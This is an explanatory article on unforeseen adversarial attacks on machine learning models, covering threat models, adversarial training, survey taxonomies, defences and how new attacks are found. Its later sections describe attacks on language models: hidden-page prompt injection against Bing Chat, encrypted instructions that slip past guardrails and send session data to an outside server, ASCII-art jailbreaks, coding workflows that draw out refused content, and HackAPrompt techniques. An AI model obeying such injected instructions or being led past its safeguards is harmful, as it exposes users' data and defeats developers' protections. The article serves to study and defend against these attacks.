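# Unforeseen adversarial attacks on machine learning models

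## When is an attack on a model unforeseen?

An adversarial attack on a machine learning model is a deliberate attempt to make the model misbehave, usually by giving it an altered input. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on image classifiers, speech recognisers and malware detectors, and more recently on chatbots and the software agents built on them. Developers respond by hardening their models against the attacks they know. An attack is unforeseen if the developer neither used nor considered that kind of attack when building the defence.

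Online advertising is a much-cited example. Ad blockers traditionally work from lists of web addresses and page code, and publishers keep changing the code to evade them. In the late 2010s, some developers tried to avoid this race by building blockers that recognise ads by their appearance. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang et al., 2023) states that advertisers now perturb the pixels of their ads to defeat blockers trained only on the previous generation of ads. The paper it cites for this, *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré et al., 2018), did find Facebook repeatedly rewriting the code behind its "Sponsored" label, but the researchers altered the pixels themselves to test what advertisers could do next.

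Tramèr and colleagues fooled all seven of the visual ad detectors they tried, with changes too faint for a viewer to notice. In one attack, the publisher lays a single mask, 99% transparent, over the whole page. The detector missed every ad in 20 screenshots of news sites that were not used to make the mask. Retraining the detector on the altered ads is a weak defense, because the advertiser can compute new alterations against the retrained model with much less work than retraining takes.

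### What the attacker may do

Let f be a classifier, x an input such as an image, and y its correct label. The perturbation set S(x) contains all the altered versions of x that the attacker is allowed to produce. If f labels x correctly, an adversarial example is any x′ in S(x) for which f(x′) ≠ y. For an ad blocker, S(x) might contain every copy of an ad in which each colour value differs from the original by at most 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. If the blocker detects the original ad but misses one of these copies, that copy is an adversarial example.

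The perturbation set is one part of a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For example, an ad network wants its ad on the screen, can study the ad blocker at leisure, and can change its own ad but not the page around it. The paper argues that without a stated threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute (an attacker free to do anything could swap the picture). *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing success rates across threat models because they measure different risks.

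Researchers usually distinguish white-box from black-box attacks by how much the attacker knows. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system and may only be able to send queries and read the answers, as with a model behind a cloud service. Grey-box attacks fall in between. Ad blockers are close to the white-box case because they run inside the user's browser, so anyone can download one and take it apart. Researchers also mostly test defences with white-box access because, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), it permits the strongest attacks and so gives the most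 accurate measure of a defence.

For images, researchers usually define S(x) by limiting the size of the change, measured with an Lp norm. If three grey pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, change by +0.01, −0.02 and +0.02, the L∞ size is the largest single change, 0.02, and the L2 size is the straight-line distance, √(0.01² + 0.02² + 0.02²) = 0.03. A common limit is L∞ ≤ 8/255, which lets every colour value in the image change by up to eight steps on the 0–255 scale.

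These measures are convenient but match human sight only roughly. If a picture of thin black and white stripes is shifted sideways by one pixel, hardly anyone will notice, yet some pixels change from black to white, which is the largest possible L∞ change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats the set of all changes within a given norm as a threat model, not as a full account of what looks similar.

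### Training against a chosen set

Given a model with parameters θ, the attacker searches the perturbation set S(x) for the input x′ with the highest loss L(θ, x′, y), a number that measures how wrong the model is about x′. The standard search method is projected gradient descent.

1. Start from a random point in S(x).
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which each pixel should move to make the model more wrong.
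3. Move every pixel a small step α in that direction.
4. If the result has left S(x), project it back to the nearest allowed point. Under an L∞ limit this means trimming any pixel that has moved too far.
5. Repeat until the loss stops rising, then perhaps start again from another random point.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, one step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) ).

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built the best-known defence around this search. They wrote the defender's task as a min-max problem:

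minimise over θ: E[ max over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ],

where E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts θ so that even the worst allowed input does little harm. In practice the developer runs projected gradient descent on each batch of training images and then trains on the results, a procedure known as adversarial training. The best models of Mądry and colleagues kept an accuracy of more than 89% on handwritten digits under their strongest attacks, and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

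Mądry and colleagues also had some reason to think that the search was thorough. For each of several images, they restarted it from 100,000 random points, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They concluded that a model which withstands projected gradient descent should withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone. This conclusion concerns how well an attacker can search S(x). Whether S(x) is the right set remains open, and the formula cannot settle it, because the defender has to specify S(x) before training begins. Mądry and colleagues chose an L∞ limit and left broader notions of similarity to future work.

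### Two definitions of "unforeseen"

The term goes back to Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in the first version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. They meant an attack that the designer of the defence doesn't know about and that leaves the true label unchanged, so that a person would still call an altered image of a dog a dog. The later version, by Kaufmann and colleagues, turns this into a rule for experiments. The tester measures the model's accuracy against attacks from a population, each with its own perturbation set. The attacker gets full white-box access to the model, but the defender must not have used any attack from the population. Whether an attack is unforeseen therefore depends on whether the defender has used it, not on what the attacker knows. Kaufmann and colleagues apply the rule in ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of image attacks.

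Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, define the term by comparing sets instead. Let S(x) be the set the defender assumed and T(x) the set the attacker really has. The attacker is unforeseen if T(x) is a strict superset of S(x) for practically every input, meaning that it contains everything in S(x) and something more. If T(x) lies within S(x), the attacker is foreseen, and the defender is on safe ground: the worst case over a smaller set cannot be worse than the worst case over a larger one. With a strict superset the worst case can only stay the same or get worse, and the defender's own measurements do not reveal by how much. (Dai and colleagues derive an upper bound on the gap under certain conditions.)

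The two definitions differ on small warps, which move pixels slightly instead of recolouring them. Suppose a model is trained only against L∞ changes of up to 8/255, and the attacker can only warp images. Kaufmann and colleagues would count the attack as unforeseen if the defender never worked with warps. Under the definition of Dai and colleagues, the attack is neither unforeseen nor foreseen, because warps cannot reproduce most of the faint noise in the assumed set S(x), so the attacker's set T(x) does not contain S(x). To cover warps, they let the attacker choose between warps and the original noise. Against one such model on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 47.47% under the noise alone to 4.38% under the combination.

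The two definitions disagree in the other direction when the attacker keeps to L∞ noise but raises the limit from 8/255 to 12/255. Dai and colleagues call this unforeseen because the new set of allowed perturbations strictly contains the old one. The same model's accuracy dropped to 28.09%. The attack probably does not meet the rule of Kaufmann and colleagues, because the defender already had it and could have run it at 12/255 by changing one number.

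Dai and colleagues' definition is easier to check, because sets can be compared on paper, whereas nobody can tell by inspecting a model which attacks its developers had seen. The rule of Kaufmann and colleagues more naturally handles real attackers, who may drop some old attacks when they add a new one. Neither definition accounts for severity. When Dai and colleagues added a recolouring attack to the noise, the attacker was unforeseen by their own definition, but the model's accuracy stayed at 47.47%.

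### Degrees of surprise

Attacks can surprise a developer to different degrees. The mildest surprise is a known attack made stronger, for example by raising the perturbation limit from 8/255 to 12/255. Such an attack still exposes a weakness. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026) reports that robust models often overfit to the one attack strength they trained on. But the developer knows that the attacker will change the strength, and can train over a range of strengths, as Hou and Liu do.

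An attack is more surprising when it makes a new kind of change through a known entry point. Warps are one example, and the attack on ad blockers is another. One of the seven detectors recognised the AdChoices logo, which many ad networks put on their ads, by average hashing. This method shrinks the image and records which pixels are brighter than the mean. Faint noise hardly changes that record, so the detector looked robust by the usual Lp measures. But when Tramèr and colleagues added up to three transparent rows or columns of pixels to the logo, the detector missed it every time, even though the page looked exactly the same.

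Attacks are most surprising when they use a new entry point or pursue a new aim. An attacker may tamper with the training data, rather than the input, to change how the trained model behaves. This is called poisoning, and it can plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen trigger is present. Developers of Sentinel, a visual ad blocker, collected training screenshots from volunteers. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a hostile volunteer could have sent in crafted ones, though they did not test this. Protecting one entry point may not protect the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that adversarial training may harden a classifier against small changes to each input without detecting a backdoor in its training set.

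Attackers' aims can also change abruptly. Someone who builds an ad blocker expects advertisers to hide ads from it, but Tramèr and colleagues showed that a Facebook user could upload a picture that made a Sentinel-like blocker remove another user's innocent post. Vassilev and colleagues list energy-latency attacks, which increase a model's computing time and power use without necessarily causing a wrong answer.

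Neither formal definition covers surprises of this last sort. Both compare sets of altered inputs given to a finished model, and both judge the attacker by the model's errors on those inputs. Poisoning acts earlier, on the parameters θ, and an energy-latency attack maximises a quantity other than L, so a developer could not account for either by enlarging S(x).

### Adaptive attacks and accidents

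An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against a particular defence, whether its basic idea is old or new. The advertiser who recomputes pixel changes against each retrained blocker is making an adaptive attack. If the changes stay within the same L∞ limit, though, S(x) stays the same, and the attack is not unforeseen to a developer who knows about such changes. This example, which Kaufmann and colleagues use to introduce unforeseen attacks, is therefore closer to an adaptive attack when taken by itself. An attack can also be unforeseen without being adaptive. Some of the altered logos that Tramèr and colleagues made to fool a text reader also fooled SIFT, a quite different image-matching method. Nobody had tuned those logos to SIFT, yet a developer relying on it might never have considered them.

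Data can also change without an attacker. CNN's website stored several versions of the AdChoices logo in one file, a common way to reduce download requests, and cropped the file on screen. This confused Ad-Highlighter, an ad blocker that examined image files one at a time. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of models that predict how their surroundings will develop, distinguishes such failures from attacks even when both come in by the same route, because they call for different safeguards. A developer needs good coverage of rare conditions to guard against accidents, and a defence that still works when attackers understand it.

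Experiments with artificial snow show the difference between random corruption and an attack. Kang and colleagues added randomly placed snowflakes to photographs and found that classifiers remained fairly accurate. They then used an optimiser to adjust the flakes to cause errors. The resulting snow was fainter but caused more errors than the heavy random snow.

### Unforeseen attacks on language models

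Two more terms belong to language models. A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection consists of instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, which turn it against its user's intent. (Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection and use the bare term more broadly.)

For language models, the perturbation set S(x) is hard to write down. A user can type anything, so a cautious developer would have to include every possible text. Every jailbreak would then lie inside the assumed set, and none could be unforeseen by the definition of Dai and colleagues. But no developer can search all possible texts for the worst one, let alone train against it. For these models, "unforeseen" has to mean something like what Kang and colleagues originally meant, a kind of attack that the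 people who built the defence did not know about.

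## Which attacks and defences have surveys of the field recorded?

A developer who wants to know which attacks to prepare for usually starts with a survey, an article that collects and sorts published research, because the field produces too many papers for most people to follow individually. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) counted more than 150 papers on adversarial examples in two years. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,354 on adversarial machine learning between 2021 and July 2024. Old surveys remain useful because they show what a well-read developer could have known at the time.

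### How the surveys sort attacks

Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, wrote when the main targets were spam filters and network intrusion detectors. (Their paper and the NIST taxonomy share a title.) They place each attack on three axes:

- Influence: an attack is causative if the attacker alters the training data, and exploratory if not.
- Security violation: an attack on integrity lets harmful inputs through, an attack on availability causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable, and an attack on privacy extracts confidential information.
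- Specificity: an attack may be targeted at a few particular inputs or indiscriminate.

A spammer who misspells words to get an advertisement past a filter is making an exploratory integrity attack. A business owner who trains a competitor's filter to block customers' orders is making a causative availability attack. The 2006 version of the scheme had only the integrity and availability categories, and the 2011 version added privacy.

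Biggio and Roli keep most of this scheme and give more weight to what the attacker knows. They write the attacker's knowledge as θ = (D, X, f, w), where D is the training data, X the features the model uses, f the learning algorithm and w the trained parameters. An attacker with perfect knowledge has all four, and any other attacker must estimate the missing parts, typically by training a substitute model on similar data. Biggio and Roli doubt that a completely ignorant attacker exists, since anyone who attacks an image classifier at least knows that it takes pixels as input.

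They also summarise the main attacks in a grid, with one row for attacks through test data, one for attacks through training data, and a column for each of the three aims. Four of the six cells list attacks. The cells for attacking availability through test data and privacy through training data contain only a dash.

Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, divide attacks into evasion, poisoning and exploratory attacks. They use "exploratory" only for attacks that probe a model to learn about it or its training data, whereas Huang and colleagues also include evasion. Chakraborty and colleagues also divide black-box attackers into those who know the distribution of the training data, those who can send queries of their own choosing, and those who can only collect pairs of inputs and outputs.

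The NIST taxonomy separates predictive AI, such as classifiers, from generative AI, such as chatbots. Within each part, Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's aims, capabilities and knowledge. For predictive systems they name six attacker capabilities, including control of the source code and the ability to send queries. An index numbers each attack class so that people in different organisations can be sure they mean the same class.

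The 2023 edition of the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues already covered generative models and prompt injection. The 2025 edition added a section on the security of agents and changed the term "abuse" to "misuse". In June 2025, three months after publication, NIST posted a notice of an error on the page where the index begins.

More specialised works divide the later stages more finely. *Towards Safe World Models* follows a prediction through six stages and gives an example attack for each: observations, memory, predicted futures, planning, action, and feedback. If an attack makes a robot's memory lose the position of a hidden obstacle, the model may predict a clear path and the planner may choose it. An older survey would call this a test-time attack, without distinguishing the memory from the planner.

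Maloyan's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, covers prompt injection, backdoors and attacks on agents. One target it considers is the automated judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. Maloyan separates attacks that give the judge a direct command from those that influence its verdict through the content of the answer, because they require different countermeasures.

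### The attack classes

An evasion attack uses an adversarial example to fool a trained model. An attacker with white-box access can follow the model's gradient, as in projected gradient descent. An attacker without white-box access can estimate the gradient from the model's confidence scores, search along the boundary between two answers using only the model's labels, or attack a substitute model and try the result on the real one. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent query-based methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

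Poisoning takes place before the model is finished. Let T be the clean training data, P the attacker's examples, and V some clean data for measuring the damage. Biggio and Roli write the attack as two nested problems:

choose P to maximise L(V, w*), where w* minimises J(T ∪ P, w).

Here J is the quantity the developer minimises in training, w* the resulting parameters, and L the loss on clean data. Poisoning takes much more computation than evasion because the attacker has to predict how each change in P will affect the developer's training.

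Biggio and Roli illustrate a backdoor with a classifier that mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when the stop sign carries the trigger. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, or can publish a corrupted model for others to build into their products. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data.

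Model extraction means copying a model by asking it questions. Consider a simple classifier that takes d numbers x and returns the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)).

Rearranging gives ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b, so each answer supplies one linear equation in the d weights w and the offset b. With d + 1 suitable queries, the attacker can solve for all of them, so copying a model with 20 inputs takes 21 queries. The attacker can do this calculation when a service returns exact confidence values. Chakraborty and colleagues report that researchers demonstrated extraction attacks on BigML's and Amazon's commercial prediction services.

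Membership inference is an attack that determines whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The attacker trains several models to imitate the target, and so knows which records each was trained on. The attacker then uses their outputs to train a classifier that distinguishes records in a model's training data from those outside it, and applies this classifier to the target's outputs. If the target was trained only on patients with a certain disease, finding that a person's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis.

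In model inversion, the attacker uses a model's output to infer private information about the input. An early attack used a model that predicted drug doses. The attacker knew a patient's dose and other details, tried every possible value of one genetic marker, and kept the value that fitted best. Later attacks reconstructed a person's face from their name and access to a face-recognition model. Chakraborty and colleagues caution that with deep networks, inversion may recover only a typical example that hardly resembles the real data.

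Attacks on availability make a system useless to the people who rely on it. Huang and colleagues describe how a spammer could train a filter to block so much legitimate mail that its owner switches it off. An energy-latency attack instead slows the model down, and it needs only black-box access.

Prompt injection works because a language model reads its user's request and any outside material as one sequence of text. It may therefore follow an instruction planted in a web page instead of the user's. If the model can use tools, the attacker may be able to make it run code or call a service as well as write something false. Maloyan calls this step from text to action "tool hijacking".

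Misuse of a generative model differs from most of these attacks because the attacker is the user, who usually relies on a jailbreak. Vassilev and colleagues describe a jailbreak in which the user draws a forbidden term as a picture made of keyboard characters. A chatbot that refused the plain word still gave the harmful information. Collections of jailbreaks and MITRE's ATLAS, a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, record individual techniques and cases in more detail than a survey can.

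The table shows when each class first appears in the general surveys and which of those surveys omit it. The last row comes from a specialised survey.

| Attack class | First listed | Where | General surveys without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 2011 | Huang and colleagues | None |
| Poisoning | 2011 | Huang and colleagues | None |
| Attacks on availability through mass errors | 2011 | Huang and colleagues | None |
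| Model extraction, as a class of its own | 2017 | Biggio and Roli | 2011 |
| Model inversion | 2017 | Biggio and Roli | 2011 |
| Backdoors | 2017 | Biggio and Roli | 2011, 2018 |
| Membership inference | 2018 | Chakraborty and colleagues | 2011, 2017 |
| Energy-latency attacks | 2023 | NIST taxonomy | 2011, 2017, 2018 |
| Prompt injection | 2023 | NIST taxonomy | 2011, 2017, 2018 |
| Misuse of generative models | 2023 | NIST taxonomy | 2011, 2017, 2018 |
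| Attacks on a world model's memory, predictions and planning | 2026 | *Towards Safe World Models* | All |

Some of these dates depend on what counts as listing a class. Huang and colleagues anticipated two later classes. They described attackers who reverse-engineer a classifier, though as a step towards evading it, and they analysed an attacker who knows every record in a database except one and tries to work out the last.

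### The defence classes

Adversarial training is the oldest defence still in wide use. Biggio and Roli trace it to 2004, when the designers of a spam filter repeatedly retrained the filter on simulated attacks. Adversarial training is slow and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

A detector tries to recognise and reject attacked inputs. One common method is to reject any input too far from the training data. Biggio and Roli applied this to the vision system of a humanoid robot and found that it helped only against small changes. With larger changes, a bottle of detergent produced the same internal features as a cup, although it still looked like detergent to a person. A stricter distance limit catches more attacks but rejects more legitimate inputs.

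Input cleaning removes the attacker's changes before the input reaches the model. The developer might reduce the number of colours in an image or smooth it slightly, so that many similar images become identical. Another method replaces the image with the closest match a generative network can produce. Cleaning also destroys some useful detail, so accuracy on unaltered images can fall.

Certified bounds are backed by a proof rather than by test results. In randomised smoothing, the developer adds random noise to an input many times and returns the model's most frequent answer. If that answer wins by a large enough margin, no change below a certain L2 size can alter it. The method typically certifies only some inputs, and the proof covers only the kind of change it was designed for.

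A developer can defend against poisoning by screening the training data. Huang and colleagues describe a method that trains one classifier with a candidate example and another without it, then tests both on the same data. If adding the candidate clearly increases errors, the developer discards it. In their spam-filter experiments, the method rejected every message from one family of attacks. It might well miss a backdoor, though, because the classifier would make no extra errors on test data that lacks the trigger.

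Differential privacy protects training records by adding randomness to the learning procedure. Let D₁ and D₂ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let M be the procedure. Then M is ε-differentially private if, for every possible result t,

ln( Pr[M(D₁) = t] / Pr[M(D₂) = t] ) ≤ ε.

With ε = 0.1, changing one person's record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely, so an attacker who sees the result learns very little about that person. The guarantee covers any method of analysing the result, including methods nobody has invented yet. However, adding more noise makes the model less accurate.

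Guard models are separate models that read a language model's inputs or outputs and block what looks harmful. Maloyan studied them together with two other layers of defence, written instructions to the main model and ordinary program code that filters text. Together the layers cut the attack success rate from 90% to between 15% and 25%. For automated judges, Maloyan tried a committee of seven different models that decide by majority vote. The success rate against the weakest judge fell from 73.8% to 19.3%.

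System-level limits restrict what a model can do after an attack has succeeded. Maloyan's defences for agents use a table of permitted tool calls for each session and run any code the agent writes in an isolated environment. In tests on 847 scenarios involving the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to tools, the average attack success rate fell from 53.7% to 12.4%. Because such limits do not depend on recognising the attacker's wording, they should help against unfamiliar injections, but they cannot stop an attacker who needs only the permitted tools.

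Surveys' lists of defences have not grown as their lists of attacks have. In 2018, Chakraborty and colleagues described nine types of defence against adversarial examples and concluded that none worked against every attack. In 2025, Vassilev and colleagues named three defences against evasion attacks that had held up or showed promise: adversarial training, the only one also on the 2018 list; randomised smoothing; and formal verification, which checks a model's behaviour mathematically.

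Chakraborty and colleagues called one of their nine defences the most effective to date. It trains a classifier to put attacked images in a separate class, which makes it a kind of detector. Vassilev and colleagues are much less optimistic about detection. They cite one study that bypassed ten detection methods and another which found that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as defending against them. They also warn that developers adopt many defences that seem to work in practice but lack proof, and that new attack techniques may defeat these defences. *A reading survey on adversarial machine learning* (2023) describes existing defences as reactive and finds no proactive framework for handling new attacks.

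### What a survey's silence means

A survey may omit an attack because nobody has invented it yet. Huang and colleagues could hardly have listed prompt injection in 2011, because no chatbots then read web pages for their users. A developer who treated their list as complete would have been right about spam filters for a while, but would have missed attacks on later systems.

Surveys also miss attacks that have already been published. The 2018 survey by Chakraborty and colleagues omits backdoors, although the two backdoor papers that Biggio and Roli cite date from 2017. Biggio and Roli's grid of attacks has a dash where attacks on privacy through training data would go. Six years earlier, Huang and colleagues had described the possibility that an attacker who controls some training examples could manipulate the system into revealing others. Chakraborty and colleagues report a worked example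 from 2017, in which one participant in a shared training project injects fake samples to induce another to reveal more about its private data. Biggio and Roli called their grid simplified and said that they did not cover privacy attacks in detail.

An attack recorded in one field can still surprise researchers in a neighbouring one. Biggio and Roli complain that many researchers date adversarial machine learning from 2014, when the work on deep networks became famous, although others had studied attacks on spam filters since 2004. They describe Mądry and colleagues' projected-gradient attack as a rediscovery of a method already used against other classifiers.

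Treating the failure of known attacks as evidence of safety is also risky. In 2013, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and tried hard to fool it. Their most aggressive strategy worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files they tested. They suspected that the detector's complex nonlinear mathematics made it hard to fool. Biggio, Roli and others then designed a successful attack that followed the gradient of nonlinear classifiers. Šrndić and Laskov later used this attack to show that PDF detectors of the same general kind were vulnerable. The low figure reflected the weakness of the earlier attack, which was better suited to linear classifiers.

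Real attackers may not use the methods that surveys mostly cover. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial system for detecting phishing pages, which imitate trusted websites to steal passwords. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than computing gradients.

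### Do new attacks fit the old categories?

One could object that these gaps matter little because, although individual attacks keep changing, most fit categories of stage and aim that have existed since 2011. For example, a backdoor is a causative integrity attack, and membership inference is an exploratory attack on privacy. Vassilev and colleagues still use integrity, availability and privacy as headings in 2025. On this view, a developer who protects every stage against every aim faces little risk from a new technique.

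The categories have lasted well, partly because Huang and colleagues' definitions cover every possible attack. An attack is causative if it influences the training data and exploratory if it does not. An attack that defeated every existing defence would fit these categories just as well.

Correctly categorising an attack may do little to help defenders stop it. Around 2005, spammers began to put their messages inside images. In the scheme of Huang and colleagues, this was an exploratory integrity attack, as was misspelling a suspicious word, but filters that analysed text could not read the images. Developers had to add tools to recognise known spam images and extract text from others. When spammers began to obscure the images with noise, developers had to add tools that analysed the images' visual features.

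Some later attacks do not fit neatly into Biggio and Roli's grid. Its availability column covers misclassifications that disrupt normal operation. The column's name suggests that an energy-latency attack could fill its empty cell, but such an attack need not cause any misclassification. Misuse is even harder to place. A chatbot that gives a user dangerous instructions has not necessarily made an error, become unavailable or revealed private data, and Vassilev and colleagues list misuse as a separate kind of violation. They list prompt injection under misuse and all three of the older aims, so knowing only the attacker's aim is little help in stopping it.

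Categorising attacks by stage and aim is more useful for planning a search, because a developer can ask whether an attack could exist in each empty cell of the grid. Attacks did exist in both of the cells that Biggio and Roli left empty. They recommend that designers model possible attackers, simulate their attacks and prepare countermeasures before releasing a system. But they concede that designers can only model threats they can already describe, and they leave the remaining "unknown unknowns" as an open problem.

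## How are new kinds of attack found?

Most new kinds of attack are found in one of four ways. A researcher may question an assumption behind existing defences, or notice that companies have started using models for a new task. People or programs may search for attacks in bulk, or a system may misbehave in ordinary use and somebody reports it. In each case, the attack works because developers assumed something false.

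### Questioning an assumption

In 2017 the strongest defences for image classifiers protected against small changes to pixel values. But pictures can look alike and still have very different pixel values, as the shifted stripes described earlier do, so these defences did not cover every harmless-looking change. Three groups of researchers exploited this gap by moving, bending and recolouring images.

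Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, made the simplest change, rotating each picture by up to 30 degrees and shifting it by up to about a tenth of its width (3 pixels for CIFAR-10). A person would notice the rotation but still give the picture the same label. They tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal positions and five vertical positions. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier was 93% accurate on the original pictures and 3% accurate on the worst version of each. A classifier hardened against L∞ noise was 6% accurate on the worst versions. On handwritten digits, the hardened classifier did worse than the ordinary one, at 1% against 26%.

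The same experiments also showed that gradient search, the standard method, can miss most of the damage that turns and shifts cause. Mądry, one of the researchers, had earlier found with other colleagues that it came reliably close to the worst case under an L∞ limit. With turns and shifts, gradient search left the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier 63% accurate, while taking the worst of ten random attempts cut accuracy to 20%. The loss rises and falls many times as a picture turns, so a search that only climbs tends to stop on a low peak.

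Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, bent the image instead. For every pixel in the new picture, an optimiser chooses a small displacement, and the pixel takes the colour at the displaced point in the original. The optimiser minimises

L_adv + τ · L_flow,

where L_adv is low when the classifier gives the wrong answer that the attacker wants, L_flow is high when neighbouring pixels move differently, and τ sets the balance. The second term makes the picture bend smoothly rather than break up. Against a CIFAR-10 classifier adversarially trained with projected gradient descent, the warps succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 21% for an established attack on pixel values. The comparison is not quite even, because the pixel attack had a fixed limit and the warps only had a penalty for roughness.

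Xiao and colleagues also showed 93 people pairs of photographs, one original and one warped, for two seconds. The participants picked the warped one as more realistic in 47% of trials, where 50% would mean they could not tell the difference. However, those photographs came from an attack on an ordinary model, and warps that defeat a hardened model may be easier to see.

The third group started from the fact that noise has to be faint because it changes each pixel separately. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, reasoned that a larger change could pass unnoticed if it was uniform. Their attack applies one function f to every pixel:

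(x₁, …, xₙ) → (f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)).

The attack changes all pixels of the same colour in the same way, so all pixels of one red, for example, become the same slightly different red. In one version, each colour value could move by about 25 steps on the 0–255 scale, three times the usual limit for noise. The strongest version cut an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 92.2% to 3.0%. Accuracy still fell to 4.1% when every picture was first converted to black and white, because the attack can also change brightness.

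Laidlaw and Feizi also proved that combining two kinds of change can produce images that neither kind can produce alone. For example, suppose two pixels both have brightness 0.8, and an attacker can darken the whole image by up to 10% and then change each pixel by up to 0.03. Darkening takes both pixels to 0.72, and noise can then raise the first to 0.75. Noise alone could not move the second pixel by 0.08, and darkening alone would keep the two equal. A developer who had covered each change separately would not have covered this image. Against a hardened classifier, colour changes alone left 59% accuracy, while colour changes, warps and noise together left 5.7%. Most of that drop did not require colour changes, because warps and noise alone left 8.6%.

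### Giving a model a new job

Early research on attacking chatbots assumed that the attacker was the person typing. That assumption became unsafe when companies connected language models to search engines and email. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the resulting attack, indirect prompt injection, in *Not what you've signed up for*. Before products such as Bing Chat came out, they had guessed what companies would sell next and built mock applications with search, email and memory, which let them try the attack early.

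They then tested Bing Chat itself. Microsoft's Edge browser let the chatbot read the page the user had open, and the researchers put instructions in a part of the page that readers don't see. In one test, the chatbot made small talk with a user posing as a journalist, learned a name, and urged the user to follow a link containing that name. In the mock email application, an injected message got the assistant to forward it to the user's contacts, as a computer worm would. At the time, Bing Chat ended a session if the user typed a jailbreak, but let similar text through when it came from a page. Greshake and colleagues give demonstrations rather than success rates, and their attack on the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot worked much less well inside larger programs. Still, many of their injections worked on the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes.

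Greshake and colleagues also disguised an injection in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, and predicted that models able to run code would allow attackers to use encryption. Three years later, in August 2026, SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* described a new attack of this kind by researchers at the security company Adversa AI. A web page contains encrypted text, which the model decrypts with its own code-running tool and then obeys. The safety filter checks the text only while it is encrypted. Developers had assumed that the filter and the model received the same text, and that the output of the model's own tool could be trusted. In a test on xAI's chatbot Grok, the decrypted instructions made it send private data from the user's session to an outside server.

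Another new job is writing software. *Refused in Chat, Written in Code* (Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested four models from Anthropic and Google on 204 harmful requests each, using GitHub Copilot, which by then could edit files and run programs over many turns. When asked directly, the models complied in 8 of 816 cases. Kumar and Maple then spread the same requests over an ordinary-looking programming project, in which the requests were data for the software to process. After about six exchanges the models began to write the forbidden answers into the project's files, and they eventually did so in all 816 cases. Two experts checked every answer and counted only those specific enough to use.

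This result contradicts the assumption that a model which refuses a request in conversation will refuse it everywhere. Kumar and Maple also ruled out two simpler explanations, because putting the request in a data file, or asking for the answer as a single code edit, again succeeded in only 8 of 816 cases. They did not establish which part of the longer workflow made the attack succeed, and they tested only one coding tool, so the perfect score may not carry over to others.

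### Searching on a large scale

The cases so far began with somebody's idea about where a weakness might be. A competition lets thousands of people try their own ideas at once. In 2023 more than 2,800 people entered HackAPrompt, where the aim was to make a language model print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key instead of doing its assigned task. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) reports that the organisers had followed best practice in writing the ten challenges and believed them robust, but participants solved nine of them within a few days.

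One technique was new to the organisers, who named it Context Overflow. A language model can handle only a limited amount of text, including its own reply. Participants padded a prompt with thousands of characters, leaving the model just enough room to write the set phrase. This helped against models that would otherwise have kept writing and so failed to give the exact answer. Developers had considered what text an attacker could give a model, but not that the attacker could use it to limit the length of the reply.

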